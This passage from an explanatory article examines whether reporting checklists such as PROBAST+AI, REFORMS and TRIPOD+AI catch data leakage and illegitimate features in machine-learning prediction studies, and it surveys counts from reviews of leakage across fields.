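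Question 4.5, on whether the developers avoided data leakage when they split the data, is easy to misread because Moons and colleagues define leakage as development data getting into the evaluation. A model with many illegitimate features can therefore pass if its split is clean. A "no" to one question doesn't automatically mean a high risk of bias, but a "no" to question 2.4 usually should, because one late feature can account for most of a model's score.

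### Whether checklists reduce errors

There seems to be no direct evidence that any of these four instruments reduces the number of illegitimate features. Kapoor and Narayanan tested their info sheets on the four flawed civil war papers and concluded that the sheets would have exposed every error. But they already knew the errors, and the papers' authors hadn't filled in the sheets. Someone who doesn't know that an imputation method is wrong might describe it too vaguely for a referee to notice. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that nobody can verify the answers without code and data, that false answers may reassure reviewers, and that subtle leakage can go unnoticed if neither authors nor reviewers know machine learning.

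There is better evidence that checklists improve reporting. *REFORMS* cites the machine learning conference NeurIPS, where about half of the papers submitted in 2018 came with code and data. In 2019 the organisers introduced a checklist that recommended including them, and the share rose above 75%, though other changes that year may have contributed. Shared code can still be wrong, but sharing it helps others find mistakes.

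Later work on these instruments has not filled the gap. *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (2025) presents a system for scoring how completely papers report what the guideline requires, not whether their features are legitimate. *Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia*, a 2026 review of models for a dangerous complication of pregnancy, used the original 2019 version of PROBAST, partly because many of the papers left out details needed for PROBAST+AI. Ratings made with the newer version would mostly have reflected poor reporting rather than demonstrated bias.

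AI Snake Oil concedes that a checklist is "far from enough". Checklists still help referees, because authors find it harder to dismiss a request that comes from a published standard.

### How common the problem is

Kapoor and Narayanan's survey identified 22 reviews that had found leakage in a total of 294 papers across 17 fields. By May 2024, the list on their website had grown to 41 reviews, covering 648 papers in 30 fields.

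Only seven of the 41 reviews found illegitimate features. Those seven account for 228 papers affected by leakage, including 156 on court decisions. Five of the seven also found other kinds of leakage, and the list doesn't show which papers had which kind, so the number of these papers with illegitimate features could be well below 228.

The true number of affected papers could also be much higher. Most of the reviewers read only the papers, not the code or data, which is partly why Kapoor and Narayanan call their totals a lower bound.

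The totals can't be turned into a rate, because the list includes only reviews that found errors. Fields that nobody has reviewed are missing, and several entries each concern a single flawed paper. Among the reviews that state how many papers they examined, the affected share ranges from 15% to 100%, which reflects how the reviewers chose papers as much as differences between the fields.

Reviews of one error in one kind of study give more meaningful rates. In such reviews, 40% of hospital studies used diagnosis codes from the same stay, and 122 of 169 kidney disease studies classified patients' current condition. Even these rates can't show whether a particular model has the error.
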